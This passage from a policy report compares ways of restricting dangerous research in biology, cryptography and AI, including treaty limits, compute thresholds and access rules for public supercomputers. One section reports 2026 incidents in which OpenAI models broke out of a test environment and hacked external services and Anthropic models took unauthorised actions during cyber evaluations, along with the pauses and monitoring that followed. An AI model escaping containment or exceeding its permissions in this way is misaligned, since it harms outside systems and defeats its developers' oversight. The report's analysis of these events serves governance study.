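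The prohibition was still not fully in operation in late 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November or mid-January. NIH's implementation notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept on hold the research that the agency had already flagged. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still described those projects as paused in late November, a week after the earlier deadline. It also listed the draft biosafety policy as under consideration. By then, projects that stopped in mid-2025 for what should have been a few months had been on hold for well over a year.

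### Listing agents or describing results

A restriction on research can name the organisms people may not work with or describe the results they may not produce. Galen Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), written for a federation of American biology societies, describes the 2026 policy as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a focus on the possible consequences of the research.

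The older rules were less simple than this suggests. The US dual-use policy of 2012 applied only to projects that used one of 15 listed agents and were likely to produce one of seven effects. The 2017 framework had no list. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven results in the 2026 policy already appeared in a well-known 2004 report on dual-use biology. The new policy removed the requirement that the agent be on a list.

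Researchers and auditors can quickly check a list, but it fails when the danger comes from an organism that nobody thought to include. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had added an immune-system gene to mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that were normally resistant and many that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people and was not among the 15 agents in the 2012 policy, but it is related to smallpox, and the experiment showed a way to defeat a vaccine.

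A rule about results would cover the mousepox work, although perhaps only after the fact. The scientists did not expect their virus to overcome vaccination, so in an honest application they would have declared the project harmless. This is presumably why the 2026 policy covers research that "achieves" a listed result as well as research that seeks one.

Rules based on results can also restrict work on treatments, as happened with MERS, a coronavirus that does not naturally make ordinary mice ill. To test drugs and vaccines, researchers adapted the virus until it caused disease in mice. That made it more harmful to a mammal, so the 2014 pause applied, and NIH had to grant exceptions. The same work would change the range of hosts the virus can infect, which is one of the seven results in the 2026 policy. Whether the policy prohibited it would depend entirely on a judgement about consequences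 for society.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, claims that the policy replaces complex and subjective rules with a single clear standard. That seems optimistic, because reviewers who struggled to agree on what was "reasonably anticipated" now have to decide what counts as a "substantial risk" and as a "significant" consequence. A footnote in the policy also directs them to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm, which is hard to reconcile with a flat prohibition.

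An AI laboratory would have the same difficulty, but worse. Neither a list of forbidden subjects nor a ban on flaw-finding would keep a dangerous skill out of a general model. If the laboratory banned projects by their expected result, it would have to predict a model's abilities before training it, and those abilities often surprise developers. A duty to stop and report within 24 hours would help, but the laboratory would already have the model by then.

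### What the restrictions stopped

The available figures count projects rather than outcomes. Nobody can observe a pandemic that a cancelled experiment would have caused, or know which treatments the paused projects would have produced. Delays are easier to measure, and have consistently been longer than researchers were told to expect.

Since the 1976 Guidelines, NIH and other American agencies have enforced most of these rules as conditions of funding, so the rules' reach depends largely on who pays for the research. In 2022 a team at Boston University made a hybrid of two variants of the covid virus, which killed 80% of the infected mice in one experiment. NIH asked why it had not been told in advance. The university replied that it had used its own money for the experiments and that the hybrid was less deadly than the original virus, which had killed all the mice. But the Omicron variant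 had killed none, so whether the team had made a virus more dangerous depended on which of the two parent viruses was used for comparison.

The 2026 policy closes part of this gap. Institutions that take federal life-science funding must report dangerous gain-of-function work funded by others, but are only encouraged to stop it. An organisation with no federal money does not have to report such work. According to the policy, stopping all American research of this kind would require new legislation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes that a government working group will consider measures for privately funded research.

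Gilbert's trip to Porton Down shows that researchers will travel to get round a restriction, but there are no good figures on how much work has moved abroad or to private funders. The new reporting duty could provide some for American institutions. The review body must also publish an annual report on its recommendations, which would make its caseload easier to interpret than the 2017 panel's.

### Mirror bacteria

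The best case for banning a class of research concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things almost always use only one form of each. Their proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, for example, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

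In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and the scientists thought that many human, animal and plant defences would fail to respond properly to reversed ones. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably have trouble attacking it too. If a mirror bacterium could find enough food outside the laboratory, it might spread through many ecosystems, and people would have no obvious way to remove it. Some of the 38 scientists had previously worked towards making mirror cells.

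"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. A ban would therefore cause unusually little disruption, since no laboratory would have to close a working programme and no patient depends on mirror bacteria. The main practical benefit of mirror chemistry could be new drugs, because the body breaks down reversed molecules slowly. Chemists can make these molecules without building a living cell, and the paper supported continuing that work.

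The disagreement since then has mostly been about which work to restrict, which scientists discussed at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. A ban on only the finished organism would let researchers complete nearly all the steps towards it, while a ban on the main components could obstruct useful chemistry. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued that year that studying mirror molecules should be treated separately from creating mirror life. An advisory committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells.

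In July 2026, the US government adopted the scientists' main recommendation in a footnote to its policy. The footnote specifies that the first of the policy's seven prohibited results includes "creation of mirror organisms". Wain-Hobson, who is usually critical on this subject, called the footnote excellent. The prohibition binds only recipients of federal money, and it is unclear which intermediate steps are covered.

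A shared AI laboratory could copy this kind of ban only for projects that are as easy to describe in advance and to separate from useful work as the banned biology experiments.

### What virologists object to

Most researchers who oppose the 2026 policy accept that some experiments are too dangerous but think the definition covers too much. The American Society for Microbiology, now known as ASM, said in a public statement that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down research in them would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease and biosafety specialists similarly warned that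 limiting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared.

When the president signed the executive order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that this research does not prevent pandemics and could cause one through an accident, as Reason reported. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition on such work.

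His worry about accidents has some historical basis. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. But the virus was a stored natural strain, so a ban on enhancing viruses would not have prevented its release. Better containment might have prevented it, and that is closer to what Segal wants.

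In August 2026 the virologist Ian Lipkin and the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that gain-of-function research is essential for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson replied in *Headwinds and harm* that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and asked for one example of the dangerous kind helping to develop a test, drug or vaccine.

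Defenders could point to a 2017 report from Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina and its partners that the drug remdesivir worked in mice infected with a mouse-adapted SARS virus. Doctors gave the drug to covid patients three years later. Wain-Hobson could answer, perhaps rightly, that a virus adapted to mice isn't dangerous in his sense, but the ban would then need a definition that reliably exempts such work.

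The benefits of the ferret experiments are harder to show. One of their original aims was to help surveillance teams judge the threat from new bird flu viruses, and those teams have looked for the mutations the experiments identified. But it is difficult to name an outbreak that this prevented, and the pandemic that arrived in the following decade came from a coronavirus. The critics have the stronger argument about experiments that deliberately make a pandemic more likely if a pathogen escapes.

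Their assurance that research on natural viruses is safe from the ban is less convincing. Wain-Hobson writes that neglecting natural viruses would be a dereliction of duty. He gives the example of an outbreak on a cruise ship, where scientists could reassure the public because they already knew how Andes hantavirus spreads. Yet in October 2026 NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases on condition that it did not hunt for new viruses in wildlife. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that researchers consider this condition at odds with the network's mission. Wildlife sampling can infect people, but it does not enhance a virus, so the condition gives some support to virologists who fear that one restriction will lead to others.

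### Designing a virus on a computer

The 2026 policy mostly does not restrict computational research. Scientists may use federal money to build a model that designs new biological agents and to produce designs with it. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make one of those agents in a laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group to follow developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy gives that group no power to stop a project.

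This line made more sense when few people could produce a useful design and turning one into a working virus was the hard part. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed in *Nature* that dual-use policies should account for the risks from AI while recognising the benefits of modifying viruses.

A shared AI laboratory could therefore train a model to design viruses without breaking the main American restriction on dangerous biology, and whoever tried to make one of those viruses would have the duty to stop. The exemption does not apply if the work involves a country, institution or person of concern, so a laboratory that included China could lose American funding for a biological model that a laboratory without China could build.

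## Restrictions on research in cryptography and AI

A government can try to stop a virus experiment by refusing the grant, inspecting the laboratory and controlling who buys the pathogen. It has fewer ways to stop research that needs only ideas and a computer. The US government faced this problem in the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish work on cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes.

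### The 1977 letter

For decades the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, did most of the research in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. According to an internal NSA history, the agency regarded the method as classified, although it accepted that the two men had worked it out without secret material.

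The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, planned a symposium for 1977 that included several cryptography papers. Before it took place, a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the IEEE that it and the authors might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The IEEE went ahead anyway, as Wallerstein recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), though some professors presented their graduate students' papers to ensure legal backing from their universities. The government took no action. The NSA's director denied any attempt at suppression and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

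The government also had formal powers to keep inventions secret. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep the principles of an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them within the year.

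### Voluntary review and why it faded

In 1980 the American Council on Education, a universities' association, set up a study group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. In 1981 they settled on voluntary review.

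An author would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to comply.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It objected to only two, and reached an agreement with everyone involved in both cases. But authors submitted their papers voluntarily, so the low number of disputes is weak evidence about researchers who did not take part. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one containing a radical advance, might be published before anyone had recognised its importance. Davida was the only member of the study group to dissent. He argued that reviewers could not easily separate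 basic research from knowledge about working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be a first step towards a compulsory one.

The government had more control over research it funded. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, that publishing the likely results of two proposals would seriously harm national security. The proposals came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA encryption method. The foundation funded both, but it required Adleman to submit any results that might need classification and to withhold them for up to sixty days while it reviewed them.

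The voluntary scheme probably faded because the conditions that made it workable disappeared. Wallerstein listed these conditions in 1982: the field had a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency understood the subject. As banks and then internet companies began to need encryption, the field grew in many countries where researchers had no reason to consult the NSA. In 1989 the agency objected to a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle of Xerox. The company withheld it, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online.

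Wallerstein pointed out that too much secrecy could also weaken national security, because businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage.

### GPT-2 and the cost of copying

AI developers faced a similar decision in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it gave some research partners access to study possible misuse.

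By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay had also become much less effective, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University had released their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's approach was closer to tiered access, since it controlled who got the result and when but never restricted the research itself.

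Copying a leading model has since become much more expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing as training GPT-2. Two graduates could not repeat that on a student budget, and a training run of that size needs a data centre that a government can find.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for restricting AI research is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It sets out a full treaty under which the United States and China would lead other countries in halting progress towards superintelligent AI. The proposal comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built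 with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the compute they need
- methods for spreading training across many sites, or otherwise evading the treaty's limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

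Officials would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited, and controlled activities could continue under monitoring. Countries that signed the treaty could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. A flaw-finding model might well qualify for this exemption if the laboratory made it by giving an existing model modest extra training. The treaty targets superintelligence and would leave many dual-use problems of today's models unaddressed.

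The draft would also limit training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone could carry out smaller runs without permission, including one the size of GPT-2's, which took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP by Belfield's figures.

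A technical body would run the system. Its research division, with a representative from each member country, would interpret the restricted categories and could change them. In an emergency, the body's head could move a boundary immediately for thirty days. An Executive Council would oversee the technical body, starting with two members, the United States and China, each able to veto its decisions. European governments that paid for a shared AI laboratory would therefore have to follow research rules they could not block.

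The treaty's limits on chips would be easier to verify than its limits on research. Every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Checks on research would rely on interviews with scientists, records of where they work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. But they concede that a small group working on a different approach to AI with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

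The MIRI draft's provision for surprise inspections has a more basic weakness. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model here, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Without such a rule, each of the two main powers would depend on its own intelligence services to detect violations by the other.

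A shared laboratory could not train a frontier model while the treaty was in force. But Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, so such a laboratory might eventually be allowed to train one. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments are not yet willing to adopt their plan.

### Red lines and the EU's research exemptions

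More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. It urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours that AI must never be allowed, with strong enforcement. Its examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human approval.

Most of these red lines concern what an AI system does or what people use it for. They leave open whether a laboratory may study the forbidden behaviour in a closed system, which a safety centre would need to do. The call also did not propose an inspection agency. Some supporters of red lines consider a CERN for AI a distraction because they think the world needs enforcement more than research.

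The EU's AI Act mostly regulates products, not research. Article 2(6) exempts AI built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system before anyone sells it or puts it into service. The Act therefore would not apply to a European team's research on a much more efficient training method, though the MIRI draft would restrict that work.

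The exemption for scientific research may be narrow. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, emphasises the word "sole" and notes that the Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research without defining either. He turns to EU chemicals law, which distinguishes the two kinds of research by scale and purpose. By that standard, training a small model to misbehave in order to study the failure is scientific research, while trying to get better performance from a company's chips is probably product-oriented.

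Both tests would be hard to apply to a CERN for AI. Pistillo gives the Large Hadron Collider as an example of research that is clearly scientific but not small, and he points out that a general finding may later be used in a commercial model. A shared laboratory could probably claim the exemption for a model it built only to study, but its claim would be much weaker once its members used the model in hospitals or ministries.

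### What the companies paused in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading developers stopped some of their own research. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cyber evaluations.

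Both companies paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Models often run code and use other software tools at this stage, so a badly isolated task can give them a way into real systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The table combines the companies' posts with press reports.

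| Work paused | Length of the pause | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Ended by 18 August, with tighter controls |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI: some smaller experimental training runs | No end date given | Still on hold on 1 September |
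| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most training resumed by 31 August; some environments still paused |
| Anthropic: its own cyber tests of unreleased models | Brief | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models | No end date given | Still paused on 31 August |

OpenAI's restart dates come from its *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the scope of Anthropic's pauses, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* notes that the company did not say when outside evaluations would resume. By December 2026, OpenAI's two-week pause, the hold on its largest run and Anthropic's pause of its own tests had ended. The rest had no announced end date, and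 OpenAI had begun another pause in late September.

After these pauses, as after the 1974 moratorium on genetic engineering, work resumed under better containment. OpenAI isolated its experiments more strictly from the internet and began monitoring all reinforcement learning in which its stronger models used tools. It estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. Anthropic built a classifier, an automatic detector of bad behaviour, for its risky environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, some environments would stay closed until staff had reviewed them by hand, and others until an improved classifier was ready.

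Neither company gave up a field of research, and each decided for itself when the danger had passed. Members of a shared laboratory would be unlikely to accept its managers making that decision alone.

### Restricting by topic

A topic ban, such as a list of forbidden pathogens, is easy to check before work starts. Its main fault is stopping defensive work on the same subject. When Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations, it prevented accidents but stopped independent testers from finding out how well its unreleased models could hack. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment research to its new secure systems first.

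Some safety research also makes models more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's wishes, and it later helped turn language models into commercially successful chatbots. A ban on improving general-purpose models might have blocked the technique. The MIRI draft exempts specific applications to protect useful work, but a method that trains a medical model with a tenth of the usual compute would probably work on a general model too. The draft's research division would have to decide many such cases.

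### Restricting by capability threshold

A capability threshold targets the danger more directly and leaves research unrestricted until a model reaches it. In Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable.

Like the biology rules about results, however, a threshold may take effect only after a model has gained the ability it covers. OpenAI said on 7 August that Astra might reach its critical level for cybersecurity, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did reach that level. It based this on tests of the trained model, which found and used two previously unknown flaws in one of them. The threshold could still govern Astra's release and further training, but it took effect too late to prevent OpenAI from creating the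 ability.

Tests can also give wrong results. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model's training data had included some of the answers, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Anthropic had a more worrying problem, a false negative. It acknowledged after its incidents that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended).

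The MIRI draft lets inspectors examine intermediate versions of a model during training and halt the run if they see alarming behaviour. Repeated testing of this kind would catch some abilities early, but others may appear only when someone gives the finished model better tools.

### Restricting by compute or data

A limit on compute can apply before training begins, because developers can estimate how much a run will use. Belfield calls compute a proxy for capabilities, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities if anyone could predict them. In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The MIRI draft would ban runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of that level.

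Any such threshold becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of about three each year. Their draft would allow 16 H100 chips to remain in private hands without monitoring, and these would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two more years of progress at the historical rate, the same result would require only a ninth as many operations, which the same chips could perform in about 80 days. A single invention can also bring a large reduction at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of seven.

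This is why the draft restricts both compute and research on training methods. Without the research ban, methods that need less compute would make the compute limit obsolete, and companies could make existing methods more powerful by scaling them up if compute were not limited.

Limiting training data works less well for general skills. A model that learns to repair programs will pick up much of the skill needed to attack them, even without attack code in its training data, and anyone who has the weights could add the missing material later with a little extra training.

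### Results that cannot be recalled

The best argument for restriction, which is close to Judge Warren's in the *Progressive* case, is that governments can lift a mistaken ban but cannot take back a dangerous result. Even Scher and colleagues do not try to stop people from using large models whose weights are already public.

Acting before anyone trains a dangerous model also requires less intrusion afterwards, because inspectors can concentrate on the relatively few data centres capable of training one. Once such a model exists, governments have to watch everyone who might run it, and more people can do that because running a model takes much less computing than training it.

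The usual objection to restricting research is that rivals will produce the same results anyway, and cryptography offers good evidence for this. Between 1970 and 1974, three people at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, including versions of the Diffie–Hellman and RSA methods. GCHQ kept them secret until 1997, but American academics had independently discovered both methods by 1977.

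Anthropic made a similar argument about its own plans. In February 2026 it withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. It reasoned that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards continued. After its summer incidents, it argued for a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify. Such a slowdown would answer this objection if governments could arrange one.

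Rivals can limit how long a restriction works, and some dangers take longer to address than others. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years. Six months would help software maintainers fix a list of flaws, but it would do little for the problem that worries MIRI, which may take decades to solve.

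The objection that rivals would do the research anyway is also weaker against a laboratory that includes those rivals. If the United States and China ran one together and kept no separate programmes, a ban would bind the two countries most likely to get the result first. But if mid-sized powers ran a laboratory that worked behind the frontier, American or Chinese companies would probably already have whatever it refused to develop. Its restrictions would matter mainly by stopping it from publishing results that those companies had kept to themselves.

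## Access to public computing for AI research

The United States and the EU already run shared computing programmes for AI research, and both grade access. A newcomer can get a small allotment within days, while a team that wants a large part of a supercomputer may wait six months for an expert panel to decide. A CERN for AI that was mainly a computing centre would do the same job on a larger scale.

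Reviewers in both programmes judge whether a project is good science and whether the machine can run it. Their scoring criteria do not include the harm someone could do with the results.

### A request to the American programme

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has run as a pilot since January 2024. The National Science Foundation coordinates it, and federal supercomputing centres and private companies supply chips, cloud services and access to models. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) explains how to apply.

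If a university team wants compute to train the flaw-finder, everyone on the project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. This is normally a university or non-profit, though some companies may qualify. Foreign citizens can take part, except on a few restricted federal machines. The team must also declare any export-controlled code, proprietary data or medical records, because these limit where the job can run.

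The team would probably begin with a start-up request. It would fill in a short online form, get a decision within two weeks and, if approved, have up to three months on one system. The team can use that time to measure how long a training run takes, which it needs to know for a full request.

A full request is a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers assess its fit with the programme's focus areas, the feasibility of the method, the team's readiness and experience, and its need for computing. They also check the arithmetic behind the amount requested, and applicants who cannot show how they reached it risk rejection. In one example that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent, a team plans 200 training runs, cites earlier work in which one run took about 500 hours on an A100 (an Nvidia chip from 2020), and divides the total between two kinds of chip.

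A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines and may change the amounts. Winners hear within three months and wait another one to three weeks for their accounts. They have a year to use the allocation and must file progress reports and a final report.

The flaw-finder would do well in this process, since the focus areas include AI security and the development of open-source AI tools. But while NAIRR controls who gets the compute, it requires projects to make their results open and share them actively. A team that wanted to send its working attacks only to the affected software makers would have to explain how that met the requirement.

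Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can keep their proposals hidden from the corporate partners. This protects their ideas, but it also prevents review by staff at partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic, who probably have more practice at spotting misuse than most academic reviewers.

NAIRR Secure, a separate part of the pilot, handles research on sensitive data such as medical records. NIH and the Department of Energy lead it and provide closed systems that protect that data from leaks. These systems would do little about a dangerous model trained on harmless data. For example, a team training the flaw-finder on public code would have no reason to use them.

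### A request to EuroHPC

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers jointly with European countries and gives researchers and companies free time on them. Its AI Factories combine machines suited to AI with data, training and technical support. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 19 factories and 13 "antennas", national centres linked to them, and projects that the largest factories will have about 25,000 advanced AI chips each. A project that used all the chips in one such factory for three months could perform roughly 8 × 10²⁵ operations if they resembled Nvidia's H100. That is not far below the 10²⁶ that Belfield described as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

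As at CERN, eligibility depends on where an applicant's organisation is, not on the applicant's nationality. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list Israel, Tunisia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the countries eligible for the EU's share of time on older machines.

Companies can apply to use EuroHPC JU's AI factories through three tracks. On the smallest, staff check only eligibility and technical fit and take applications in order of arrival, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes the middle track. An expert panel reviews larger requests. Stoehr's presentation for prospective users gives decision times of two to ten days across the three tracks. Researchers mostly use other tracks, and IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* lists the decision times for those.

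| Track | Meant for | Time to a decision | How projects are chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and newcomers with small jobs | 2 working days | Order of arrival, after basic checks |
| Fast Lane | Small companies needing up to 50,000 GPU hours (hours on one AI chip) | 4 working days | Order of arrival, after basic checks |
| Large Scale | Companies needing more than 50,000 GPU hours | Up to about 10 days | Expert panel |
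| AI for Science and Collaborative Projects | Researchers, public bodies and companies in EU projects | 1 month | Peer review |
| Regular | Large computing projects of any kind | 4 months | Peer review |
| Extreme Scale | Projects needing a very large amount of machine time | 6 months | Peer review |

Bigger requests generally get closer review because machine time is scarce, but a request's size is a poor guide to its danger. Training takes about six operations per weight per token (a piece of text), by a common rule of thumb. Retraining an open-weight model with 30 billion weights on a billion tokens of attack code would therefore take about 400 GPU hours on A100 chips running at a realistic speed. That would probably fit within Playground, while a harmless climate simulation could spend months in peer review. A full Fast Lane allocation on the same chips would allow about 2 × 10²² operations,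 enough to require inspectors' approval under the MIRI draft treaty.

Peer reviewers assess the quality of proposals. For an earlier AI call, EuroHPC JU (2024) had them score each project out of five on three criteria, including the quality and feasibility of the work plan. A project needed at least three points on each criterion and ten in total. For Regular Access, EuroHPC JU explains that a committee of scientists and engineers ranks proposals by scientific and technical excellence. A well-planned project to build a tool that finds security flaws could score highly, and cybersecurity is one of the AI Factories' priority sectors.

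EU-funded research projects skip this review because EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) gives them priority on the science track and admits them without further evaluation. Many will already have stated whether others could misuse their results, because Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, asks applicants this. EuroHPC then relies on the grant-makers' judgment of those answers.

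The EU controls only part of the computing time on each machine. The host country allocates the rest under its own eligibility rules, so a team rejected by one can still apply to the other.

EuroHPC JU (2021) limited paid commercial use to civilian applications and closed it to countries and people under an EU embargo. Neither such a rule nor CERN's military clause would stop a civilian company from training the flaw-finder.

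After a project ends, users must submit a report and acknowledge the machine in their publications. Computing centres can also punish misconduct. France's atomic energy commission (CEA) reserves the right in its *TGCC User Policy* (2025) to ban anyone who breaks its computing centre's rules.

EuroHPC JU (2025) reports awarding more than 145 million node hours in five years. A node is one server in a supercomputer, and in machines built for AI it often holds four chips. This total covers only successful applicants. Michael and Middelkoop explain why NAIRR proposals fail but don't give an acceptance rate either. Without the number of applications, outsiders cannot tell how selective either programme is, or how much work a misuse check would add.

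### Know-your-customer rules for compute

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. In 2023 the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar "know-your-customer" rules for companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute. Above a set threshold, a provider would verify the customer's identity, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. One motive was that a company barred from buying advanced American chips could still rent them through the cloud.

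The US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. It would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement a year later.

Public supercomputing programmes already collect more information about their users than know-your-customer rules would require. NAIRR applicants name every team member, including students, and the programme publishes each lead researcher's name and affiliation, the project's abstract and the resources awarded. But a know-your-customer rule that covers each provider separately can miss a customer who splits a large training run between several providers and stays below the threshold at each. Sastry and colleagues consider required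 reporting of training compute and an international register of AI chips, which would give governments more complete information.

They also recommend excluding small-scale computing from such schemes, partly to protect privacy. This is reasonable if the worry is frontier training, but it would exempt the flaw-finder that uses only 400 hours of computing.

Checking identities also fails when someone steals an account. In May 2020 attackers used stolen login details to break into supercomputers in Britain, Germany and other European countries, apparently to mine cryptocurrency in at least some cases. ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, was closed to users for more than a week.

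### What an operator can infer from a job

The software that queues jobs on a supercomputer records who ran each job, how many chips it used and how long it ran. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the running time gives the most arithmetic the job could have done. If that is less than training a frontier model from scratch requires, the operator can rule out such training without looking at the user's files.

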